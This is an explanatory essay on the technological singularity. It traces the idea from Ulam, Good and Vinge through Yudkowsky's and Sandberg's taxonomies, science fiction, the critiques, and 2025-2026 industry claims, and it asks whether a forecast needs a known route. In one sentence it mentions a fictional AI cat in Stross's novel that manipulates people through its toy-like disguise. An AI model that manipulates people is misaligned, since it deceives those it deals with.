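# The technological singularity: can it be predicted without a known route?

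## What does "the technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is the idea that technical progress will at some point change human life beyond recognition. Most people who write about it expect machines more intelligent than people to cause this, though some have in mind faster progress in general, or improvements to the human brain. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving sensible answers. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and at zero it has no value. Few people who use the word about technology think anything will literally become infinite.

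Writers disagree about whether the idea is a forecast. A forecast names an event, a time and a probability, such as "a 70% chance of rain in Oxford tomorrow", so that people can score it later. A speculation is a claim about what might happen that nobody can score, though it can be useful and may even come true. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A route to a technology is a sequence of steps towards it, specific enough that people can measure progress on each step and name the obstacles. Much of the disagreement about the singularity is over whether anyone can forecast the arrival of superintelligence without a route to it.

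### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, which Ulam (1958) wrote for his friend, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. Ulam mentions a conversation about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster. He wrote that this acceleration gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

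People usually credit the phrase to von Neumann, but the wording may be Ulam's, since he was summarising one conversation from memory. The phrase does not refer to an intelligent machine, a mechanism or a date. Von Neumann did make some predictions that could be checked. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading up to the Second World War, and about its military course, were right. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and he was wrong.

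Intelligent machines came in with Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
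4. Those could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps are hard to dispute once somebody has built the machine. If people designed it, and it is better than people at designing machines, then it can design something better than itself. The fourth step is harder to defend because the definition doesn't specify how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to design. An explosion requires large enough improvements and short enough design times, generation after generation. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no further argument for it.

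Good spent more effort on whether anyone would bother to build the first ultraintelligent machine. In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He put the value of an ultraintelligent machine at about a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but admitted that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

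Good acknowledged that he was speculating and had no blueprint. He guessed that the machine would be a very large artificial neural network that worked in parallel, was fluent in ordinary language, was taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and perhaps had its parts connected by microscopic radio transmitters. Apart from the radios, these guesses have held up remarkably well. But they don't amount to a route, because they include no steps against which anyone could measure progress. Good still concluded that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. This was a forecast made without a route, since it gave an event, a deadline and a probability above one half.

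Most people now meet the idea in the form that Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave it. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, and he prepared the essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He called the Singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its cause would be the creation, by technology, of greater-than-human intelligence, which might arise in four ways:

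- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers could become so intimate that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of ways as a reason for confidence, which is fair as far as it goes, since one may work where another fails. But the four are far from independent. The first three rest largely on better computer hardware, as he said himself, and he based his window for the event, 2005 to 2030, largely on the hardware trend. (Ten years earlier he had been more cavalier still about the means, and had called the process "not important", as Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount.)

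Vinge knew both earlier texts and disagreed with each. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He thought Good had recognized the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

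### Three versions of the idea

By 2007, people were using "singularity" for several different claims, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. His short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit he co-founded, separates three schools of thought: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the event horizon. Each has a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

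The accelerating change view starts from the observation that technology helps people make more technology, so change speeds up. It therefore expects the next fifty years to bring more change than the last fifty. The strong version claims that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate, but the idea predates him. According to Fisher and Severini, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

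A flattening curve would count against this version. Vinge predicted that if no singularity were coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. The strong claim can produce a forecast, since a curve and a threshold together give a date, but the forecaster still has to say which quantity, which threshold, and how sure they are. The core claim gives no date, so it is speculation about the future, even if it describes the past well.

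The intelligence explosion is a newer version of Good's argument. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so once technology can improve intelligence, the two form a loop. Yudkowsky compared the strong claim to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers only 0.9 more, a single improvement leads to ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1 more, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117, and the growth continues until it hits some physical limit.

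So a measured number below one would count against an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad expects something like that. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. One of its examples is drug research, where a billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. This trend doesn't settle what will happen in AI research, but it shows that the loop can weaken as well as strengthen, so somebody has to measure it.

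Thorstad also points out that if intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. For this reason, most people who model an intelligence explosion assume faster-than-exponential growth, which is a strong assumption over a long period.

The basic argument for an intelligence explosion is that if machines become good enough at designing machines, progress will run away. Without a date, this is speculation, though researchers can measure part of it, and it became a forecast only when Good added a deadline. More recent work has made the measurable part more precise. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as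 well.

The event horizon view is named after the boundary around a black hole, from inside which no signal can reach an outside observer. People have been the smartest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years, so the arrival of smarter ones would make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, a person would have to play chess at its level.

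That is true of the moves, but a spectator who cannot predict any of them can still predict, with great confidence, that Deep Blue will win. "Absolutely" therefore goes too far, since we can know something about the outcome without knowing the steps. Vinge, whom Yudkowsky named as the advocate of this version, did not stick to it very strictly either. After saying that we must discard our models, he expected superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and he counted human extinction among the possibilities.

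A detailed prediction about life after superintelligence, written down beforehand and later proved correct, would count against the event horizon version. Nobody can collect that evidence until superintelligence arrives, and a determined believer could attribute a few correct predictions to luck. Of the three versions, it is the nearest to pure speculation. People can predict a date only for the horizon itself, as Vinge did when he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived outside the period he gave.

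### "The singularity will come by 2045"

Fisher and Severini give Kurzweil's date for the singularity as the mid-2040s. In the accelerating-change sense, "the singularity will happen by 2045" means that some quantity, such as the computing power that a thousand dollars buys, will pass a stated level by that year. Anyone with price lists can check that once the speaker has named the quantity and the level.

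In the intelligence-explosion sense, a singularity by 2045 means that machines will by then be designing their own successors, and that progress will have sped up sharply as a result. One could check this by looking at who is doing the research and how quickly results come. A price curve would help much less, because the process starts whenever machines become good enough at research.

In the event-horizon sense, a singularity by 2045 means that some mind will exceed the human one by then, and that nobody now alive can say what happens next. The first claim can be checked if there is an agreed test for "exceeds", but the second includes no outcome to look for.

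If computers have become cheaper exactly on schedule by 2046 but people still design them, a believer in accelerating change could say that the singularity came by 2045, and the other two camps would have to disagree. If machines instead take over their own design in 2035 and improve rapidly, everyone would agree that it came by 2045, but a person who got that date from a curve would be ten years off. The sentence "the singularity will come by 2045" also gives no probability. "Will" sounds like certainty, which nobody can justify here, so even the clearest reading needs a probability before it is a forecast.

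Yudkowsky observed that the three strong claims tend to contradict one another, although the three core claims support one another. His example is a person who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099. If the intelligence explosion is right, smarter-than-human minds will be designing the chips and will not keep to the pace human engineers set, so the trend will break. If the event horizon is right, nobody can extend the trend past that point. One can avoid the contradiction by extending the trend only as far as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which is more or less what Vinge did with his hardware trend. But the trend then gives no information about the world afterwards, which is the part most people ask about.

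### No agreed definition

Three versions is the tidy count. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings in the literature. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, included the three above (he called the event horizon a "prediction horizon") along with these six:

- Technology of any kind speeds up the development of better technology.
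- Superintelligence emerges, whether or not an explosion produces it.
- Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which posthumans or AI systems succeed humanity.
- Growing complexity and interconnection lead to a crisis, after which things must work differently.
- Growth reaches its inflexion point, where it stops speeding up and starts to slow down.
- Progress becomes infinite in a finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible.

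If the singularity is an inflexion point, it is the moment when acceleration ends, which is almost the reverse of an explosion. Sandberg thought the main meanings fell into three groups, much like Yudkowsky's, and credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noting this in 1998. He also reported that confusion over the word had done harm. Some people dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they thought the word implied a mathematical infinity, and some critics wanted everyone to stop using the term.

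Philosophers have since made the same complaint. They point out that the word has no precise definition that everyone accepts, and that attempts to define it rely on terms such as "superhuman" or "general intelligence" that are no clearer. Some would abandon the concept. Thorstad is just as sceptical of the singularity, but he carefully defines one version of it. Following earlier writers, he says that a singularity hypothesis must include a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity he chooses is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems.

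The complaint is fair when applied to the word alone, but it has less force against Thorstad's statement, which is definite enough for him to argue that it is false. Even that statement is weakened by its reliance on intelligence as a quantity, since intelligence has no agreed unit. Thorstad himself questions the suggestion that the intelligence of AI systems grew by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years, asking what "intelligence" would have to mean for that to be true.

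## What have science fiction and futurism done with the idea?

A novelist can write about the singularity without a unit for intelligence, a date or a route, because a story may assume its premise. Broderick (2012), an Australian novelist and critic who calls the event "the Spike", treats "what if" as science fiction's basic starting point. Once readers accept the premise, the story only has to be coherent. Futurists took the same premise and told people to expect it in real life. Since 2025, several heads of AI companies have gone further and said that the singularity has begun.

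### The character nobody could write

Vinge met the problem as a storyteller long before he wrote his essay. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose link to a computer makes it far cleverer. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. When Vinge tried something like it, John Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (Vinge's account of this appears in *Vinge's Law*, an online article about the problem.)

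People now use "Vinge's law" for the rule that a character cannot be much smarter than the author, who has to think of everything the character thinks of. The novelist Larry Niven pointed out that an author can partly get around this by spending months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds. This helps an author portray a faster mind, but does little to help portray one that is better in kind. Vinge made a similar distinction in his 1993 essay, calling a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weakly superhuman" and asking whether a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would ever arrive at a human insight.

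He advised writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to write about them as children or in disguise. An episode of the television comedy *Quark* persuaded him that they could also be senile. In the 1993 essay he wrote that other authors of hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, also felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put superhuman minds millions of years away, he wrote, but now, if they extrapolated honestly, such minds arrived before even an interplanetary empire. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he found this sad, since neither he nor his readers were posthuman.

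Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is a novel about the singularity that never shows it. Its characters travel one way into the future inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stands still. People whose bobbles open after a certain date in the twenty-third century find the Earth empty. The detective solves the murder at the center of the plot, but nobody establishes what happened to everyone else. Humanity may have moved on to some higher form of existence, or aliens may have attacked. (The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) describes the missing people as having fled to transcendent realms, which is more definite than the clues in the novel.) Vinge does show the approach to the singularity. The last people to enter their bobbles have by far the best technology, including personal arsenals bigger than those of whole twentieth-century countries, and leaving even slightly later makes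 a large difference.

For his later space operas, Vernor Vinge invented a galaxy where superhuman intelligence is impossible in some regions, which left room for characters with human-level minds. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he called this a "magical assumption". His 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* rules out superhuman minds across much of the galaxy, but this does not contradict his 1993 essay, in which he wrote about the real world and expected such minds on Earth within thirty years.

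In *Accelerando* (2005), the British writer Charles Stross tried to tell a story that continues through the singularity. Its nine linked stories follow three generations of one family, in parts headed "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". At the start, Manfred Macx is giving away business ideas in a sped-up version of the early twenty-first century. By the time his grandson has grown up, posthuman minds are taking planets apart to build a vast solar-powered computer and running an economy in which no human can compete. The family calls these minds the Vile Offspring, has retreated to a floating city in Saturn's atmosphere, and mostly tries to get away from them.

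Even Stross's *Accelerando* shows the singularity only from outside. As the SF Encyclopedia notes, its characters watch the remaking of the Solar System from a distance and stay essentially human, although they copy their minds into computers and come back from the dead. The superintelligence they know best is a robot cat, Aineko. Stross later explained that the cat had realized people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a furry toy, which is Vinge's "in disguise" option. Vinge thought the book was probably the most courageous walk into the singularity that anyone had written. He also recalled Stross saying that, once the story reached the 2070s, it was no longer a serious claim about what things would be like.

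Neither novel is evidence about whether a singularity will happen. Campbell may well have been right about the story, but forecasting whether a superhuman mind will exist by a given year doesn't require writing everything it would say, as a novel with such a character does.

### From a premise to a date

Kurzweil did more than anyone to present the singularity as an event that ordinary readers could expect to live to see. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a wide public, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* followed in 2024. According to *AI singularity explained*, by the journalist Harsh Shivam, Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence in about 2029 and human and machine intelligence to merge in about 2045. He bases these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a trend that he traces back to the beginning of the universe. He also extends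 the trend far into the future, and Fisher and Severini quote him as expecting intelligence to spread from Earth and "saturate" the universe, and as calling the Singularity our "destiny".

The prospect of merging with machines explains much of the appeal. Vinge's wall stands between people and minds they cannot follow, but it need not stop people whose own intelligence is also rising. A friend of Vinge's in robotics told him that the future would not be unintelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and that he intended to ride it. Kurzweil also offers his readers greater intelligence, along with a much longer life.

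Vinge was more guarded, which is odd given that he was the novelist of the two. In 1993 he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation is so valuable that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first. But he took the "if" seriously. He listed reasons why computers might fall far short of brains, and later gave a talk about what would happen if the singularity never came. He told Lightspeed that anyone who expects a particular future should also work out a plausible way for it not to arrive. He was wary of mathematical models as well, because people go on using bad ones that are easy and give definite answers. (He had, of course, relied on a simple one for his own dates.)

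Some readers wanted to act on the idea. The word "singularitarian" dates from 1991, when Mark Potts, one of a group of technological optimists called the Extropians, used it for anyone who believed in the concept. It soon came to mean a person who acts to bring the singularity about. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, but within eight months he had started to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and he turned to the question of how to make it so.

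The Singularity Summit, which the Institute launched with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, first met at Stanford in 2006 and ran annually until 2012. Singularity University opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley, with NASA's support, to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. It is not a university in the ordinary sense, and it taught a different idea of the singularity from the Institute's, which mainly concerned an intelligence explosion. Both organisations made the idea look more settled than it was. Singularity University taught students how to prepare for very rapid change, which is a separate question from whether that change will come.

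### The rapture of the nerds

In some Christian teaching, Jesus will lift believers up to heaven in the Rapture and leave everyone else behind. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture of the nerds" in *The Cassini Division*, and the joke stuck because believers in the singularity also expect a great transformation soon, think those who understand it will be ready, and hope that death may be optional afterwards. When a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". Vinge ended his 1993 essay by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that God is what mind becomes once it outgrows our comprehension. Fisher and Severini mention Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit whose ideas strongly resemble the movement's and may have influenced it directly.

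Critics have turned the joke into serious arguments. In 2012, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues published a paper called "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", meaning that the belief is held on faith, without adequate evidence or argument. In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that hopes for a transformed humanity owe less to science than to an ideology that is friendly to authoritarianism and to a newer form of eugenics. They count singularitarianism as one of seven related belief systems, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL.

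Believers have several replies. Kurzweil says that his predictions come from data, since computing has long improved exponentially, and that his critics mistakenly picture progress as a straight line. Yudkowsky wrote in his principles that the singularity would be a secular, non-mystical event. Vinge told Blaschke that he would prefer to keep the idea out of religion, because "Religious claims do not need new clothing." In 2011 *Time* magazine defended the singularity by comparing it to a weather forecast. The comparison is too generous, because people can check a weather forecast the next day.

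The resemblance to religion does not show that the prediction is false. Alchemists longed to turn base metals into gold, and nobody should hold that against the physicists who later found that one element can turn into another. A belief can be old, comforting and popular with people who fear death, and still be true. Wishful thinking also explains less than one might suppose, because plenty of people who expect a singularity, Vinge included, think it could go badly. (Religions have their apocalypses too, so this does not remove the likeness.)

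The resemblance does justify discounting enthusiasm. If people would find an idea attractive whether or not it was true, the number of people who believe it is weak evidence, and we have to look at their reasons. So the charge of faith matters more to a forecaster than the charge of bad politics. Someone who expects the singularity by 2045 purely on faith may be right, but only by luck. The believers' politics bears on whom we should trust to build the machines, but not on when the singularity would happen.

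### How a promise attracts money

Beliefs about a technology can also change what happens to it. Scholars who study this call their field the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher who helped to found it, described how promises turn into requirements. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Somebody promises a technology, in terms broad enough to interest people who want different things from it.
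2. Investors and governments cannot tell whether the promise is good, but they can see that their rivals might act on it, so staying out looks risky.
3. Their money pays for laboratories, equipment and students.
4. The researchers who took the money have to show progress, so they break the promise down into targets, and everyone starts to treat the targets as things the field must achieve.

None of these steps needs a route. Many clever people are now looking for one, and they may or may not find it.

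In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding the AI company DeepMind, used the Singularity Summit to meet Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. They had a research programme, but nobody at the time could have listed the steps from it to human-level AI.

Fisher and Severini go further, arguing that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Vinge's remark about bans helps to explain why. A company that thinks its rival will build the machine anyway sees little point in holding back, so it races, and the rival then draws the same conclusion. Some evidence suggests that people in the industry feel caught in this way. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways of slowing frontier AI development, in case they are ever needed.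 One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, rejects the idea that the outcome is fixed. He wrote in November 2026 that "this path is not inevitable" and, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), called the opposite view a form of lazy thinking. He also relayed Mark Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories, including Meta's, to spend most of their computing power on customers rather than on AI that improves itself. However, Wang's laboratory is one of the competitors, and he thinks superintelligence is close.

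Belief in a prediction can attract funding, but funding makes a route more likely to be found only if one exists. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and aimed to build intelligent computers, alarmed Britain and the United States into funding programmes of their own, and none of them produced a thinking machine. Funding also makes a successful prediction harder to interpret. If superintelligence arrives in 2045 partly because investors had read Kurzweil, he will have been right about the date, but not only because of his curve.

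### What company leaders say

Fisher and Severini describe singularitarianism as a movement that fell out of fashion, while authors such as Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, kept its assumptions and avoided its name. The word has since come back. Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, wrote: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, and he went on to say what he expected:

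- 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights.
- 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.
- By 2030 one person would be able to get far more done than in 2020.
- In the 2030s intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" and whole classes of jobs would go, but people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

The prediction for 2026 has come true. In July the AI model Fable 5 helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The prediction for 2027 is weaker, because it says "may" and so would hold even if no robots appeared.

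Altman mixes all three versions of the singularity. He says we are past the event horizon, then gives a timetable for what comes next. He describes progress as "one smooth curve", which is accelerating change. He also calls using AI to speed up AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", an early form of the loop in an intelligence explosion. He grants that this is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. His singularity is gentle largely because he defines it as something people get used to as it happens.

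In 2026 the claims became bolder. On 20 May Hassabis, now chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He called current AI agents a dress rehearsal, so he still placed the event in the future. On 22 July Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted "We are in the Singularity". Three days later Altman told a podcast "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* quotes him as expecting it to be "hugely positive". Neither Musk nor Altman gave a date for anything further. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which is a reason not to take Altman's word for it, though, as with religion, having a motive for a claim doesn't make it false.

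Musk made the claim again on 22 November, after the Riemann proof. He said superintelligence had undeniably arrived, and added "Welcome to the singularity". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. This is a fair objection if superintelligence has to be better than people at physical skills too. It has less force against the narrower claim that AI now beats the best people at some kinds of intellectual work, which the proof supports.

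Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given the fullest argument. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, reprinted in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he said "The singularity is here". He used the term to mean AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He predicted that progress would quicken in the coming years in science as a whole as well as in AI, bringing great wealth and possibly great peril.

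Clark's evidence was that AI systems had begun to do frontier work in mathematics, design viruses and drug candidates, and operate laboratory equipment. He added that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. This is impressive, but it mostly shows that AI can contribute to research, and the increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in discoveries. Clark also made a claim that economists could check. He noted that for about fifty years countries have needed more and more researchers to get the same amount of progress, and said he expects AI to change that. He didn't say when, or how sure he was.

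In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, had complained in July that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions and found that none fitted. For example, people can still switch the systems off and have not merged with them. Nick Bostrom was a little more sympathetic. He compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where it may be impossible to know from the inside that one has crossed the horizon, and he saw only the "first stirrings" of machines improving themselves. If he is right, neither Altman nor anyone else could check Altman's statement that we are past the event horizon.

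The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been met, noting that Altman had recently spoken of AI doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That remark got much less attention than the one on the podcast, but it is far closer to a forecast. It includes an event and a date, and lacks only a probability and an agreed meaning for "significant".

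## Does a prediction need a known route?

When Altman spoke of AI doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, he was describing work that his own staff could watch coming. Human-level AI, meaning a machine that does intellectual work as well as people do, is a bigger target, and many AI researchers have thought that nobody could put a date on it. Their argument is short:

1. Human-level AI depends on at least one fundamental idea that nobody has had yet.
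2. Nobody can say when an idea that nobody has had yet will turn up.
3. So nobody can say when human-level AI will arrive.

The conclusion follows unless something else is certain to take longer than the missing idea. For example, if computers could not be fast enough before 2100 and the idea was sure to be found sooner, the date would depend on the hardware, and nobody would need to predict when the idea would be found.

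### McCarthy's version

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a question-and-answer guide for general readers, that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He said a few people expected to reach human-level intelligence by writing many more programs of the existing kind and filling databases with facts. Because they had a route, they could in principle have estimated how much work remained. But most researchers, he wrote, believed that new fundamental ideas were necessary, "and therefore it cannot be predicted when human-level intelligence will be achieved".

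McCarthy still expected intelligent machines to arrive. He thought an AI system might one day raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, though no system was yet good enough to begin. He described the two main lines of research, imitating people and studying the problems the world presents, as a race. He thought both should succeed, although "both racers seem to be walking".

McCarthy's example of a problem awaiting an idea was Go, the East Asian board game, which programs still played very badly. People divide a Go position into parts, study each part, and then work out how the parts affect one another, and programs could not do this. He wrote that research would overcome this "scandalous weakness" "sooner or later". A little over eight years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, without having been programmed to divide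 the board into parts. AlphaGo combined artificial neural networks, which date from the 1950s, with a method of searching through moves by sampling how the game might continue. Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, had published an early version of that method in 2006, the year before McCarthy revised his answers.

McCarthy was right not to offer a date for Go, but he may have been wrong about what was missing. Most of the necessary ideas had already been published, but someone still had to make them work together on much faster computers. This is a problem for the first premise, because a person who doesn't know the route can't be sure that it requires an undiscovered idea.

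The first premise is also harder to defend now than it was in 2007. McCarthy wrote then that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Language models now learn mostly from text. Some researchers think that existing methods, or AI systems that do AI research, will lead to human-level AI. If they are right, the first premise is false and the argument no longer applies.

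The second premise depends on what "say when" means. Nobody can name the day of the next big earthquake in California, but seismologists can give a probability of one in the next thirty years. If "say when" means naming the year, the premise is obviously true but has little effect on forecasting, since a careful forecaster gives a probability anyway. If it means giving any useful probability, the premise would rule out forecasts altogether and needs a proper defence. Philosophers have offered two defences of this stronger reading.

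### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that nobody can rationally predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge affects history and nobody can rationally predict that growth. He was arguing against theories such as Marxism, which claimed to have found laws by which societies develop. He thought the claim about knowledge was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes this line and argues that anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would already have made the discovery, at least on paper. An article in Mises Wire, the online magazine of a free-market institute, argues more formally that if we could predict a piece of future knowledge, we would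 have it now, so it wouldn't be future knowledge.

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done it.

Both arguments are sound as far as they go, but they concern what a discovery will be, while McCarthy's argument concerns when it will happen. We can often know that we will find something out without knowing what we will find. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all the letters of human DNA within fifteen years, and it finished in 2003. Its scientists did not know the sequence in advance, but they could set a date because they had a route to it. They knew roughly how many letters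 there were and how quickly machines might come to read them.

MacIntyre's prophet could also have described the invention by its use. "Within ten years somebody will find an easier way to move heavy stones" is a meaningful prediction, and one can make it without inventing the wheel. People can likewise describe what human-level AI would do without knowing how to build it, so predicting it makes sense. But the prophet would have had no reason to say ten years rather than ten thousand. Getting from Popper and MacIntyre to McCarthy requires the further claim that nobody can estimate how long a search will take without knowing something about what they are searching for. That claim is plausible, but it is about evidence rather than logic.

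Inventions are only one of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability. *Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, describes the other three: people act in ways nobody expects, alone and in groups; social life resembles a game in which each player reacts to the others; and small accidents can have large effects. These would still make it hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive, even if everyone knew the route. Rival companies hide their plans from one another, governments have not yet decided what to permit, and a war could interrupt the supply of chips.

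MacIntyre had earlier made a much broader claim in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), which argued that scientific explanation needs a kind of predictability that social events lack, so attempts to explain them scientifically are bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objected that this would make social science impossible. The objection is a good one against the broad claim, since demographers predict next year's births quite well, but it doesn't affect the narrower point about inventions. The philosopher Charles Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the paper but argued that many human events are unpredictable for a different reason, which is that the way people interpret them is part of what makes them the events they are. This applies to the singularity more than to most inventions, because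 whether human life has changed "beyond recognition" by 2045 will depend partly on how people then understand their own lives.

### "Not important"

In January 1983 Vinge published a short opinion piece in *Omni*, a magazine of popular science and science fiction. He calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the piece he accepted the point on which McCarthy's argument rests, that the technical process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted". But he called this "not important", because we could be surer of the event than of the means (quoted in Fisher and Severini).

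We can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the route to it. If a friend leaves London for Edinburgh in the morning, we can predict that she will be there by night without knowing whether she took the train, the plane or the car, because we know that each takes less than a day. Vinge had no comparable figures for how long the ways of making a superhuman mind would take.

Vinge's 1993 essay offered a better reason: there were several ways to reach the singularity. Suppose each of his four ways had a 20% chance of success by a given year. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If all four depended entirely on the same advance in hardware, it would stay at 20%. His four were much closer to the second case. Even if the routes were independent, estimating the chance of success for each would take some knowledge of that route.

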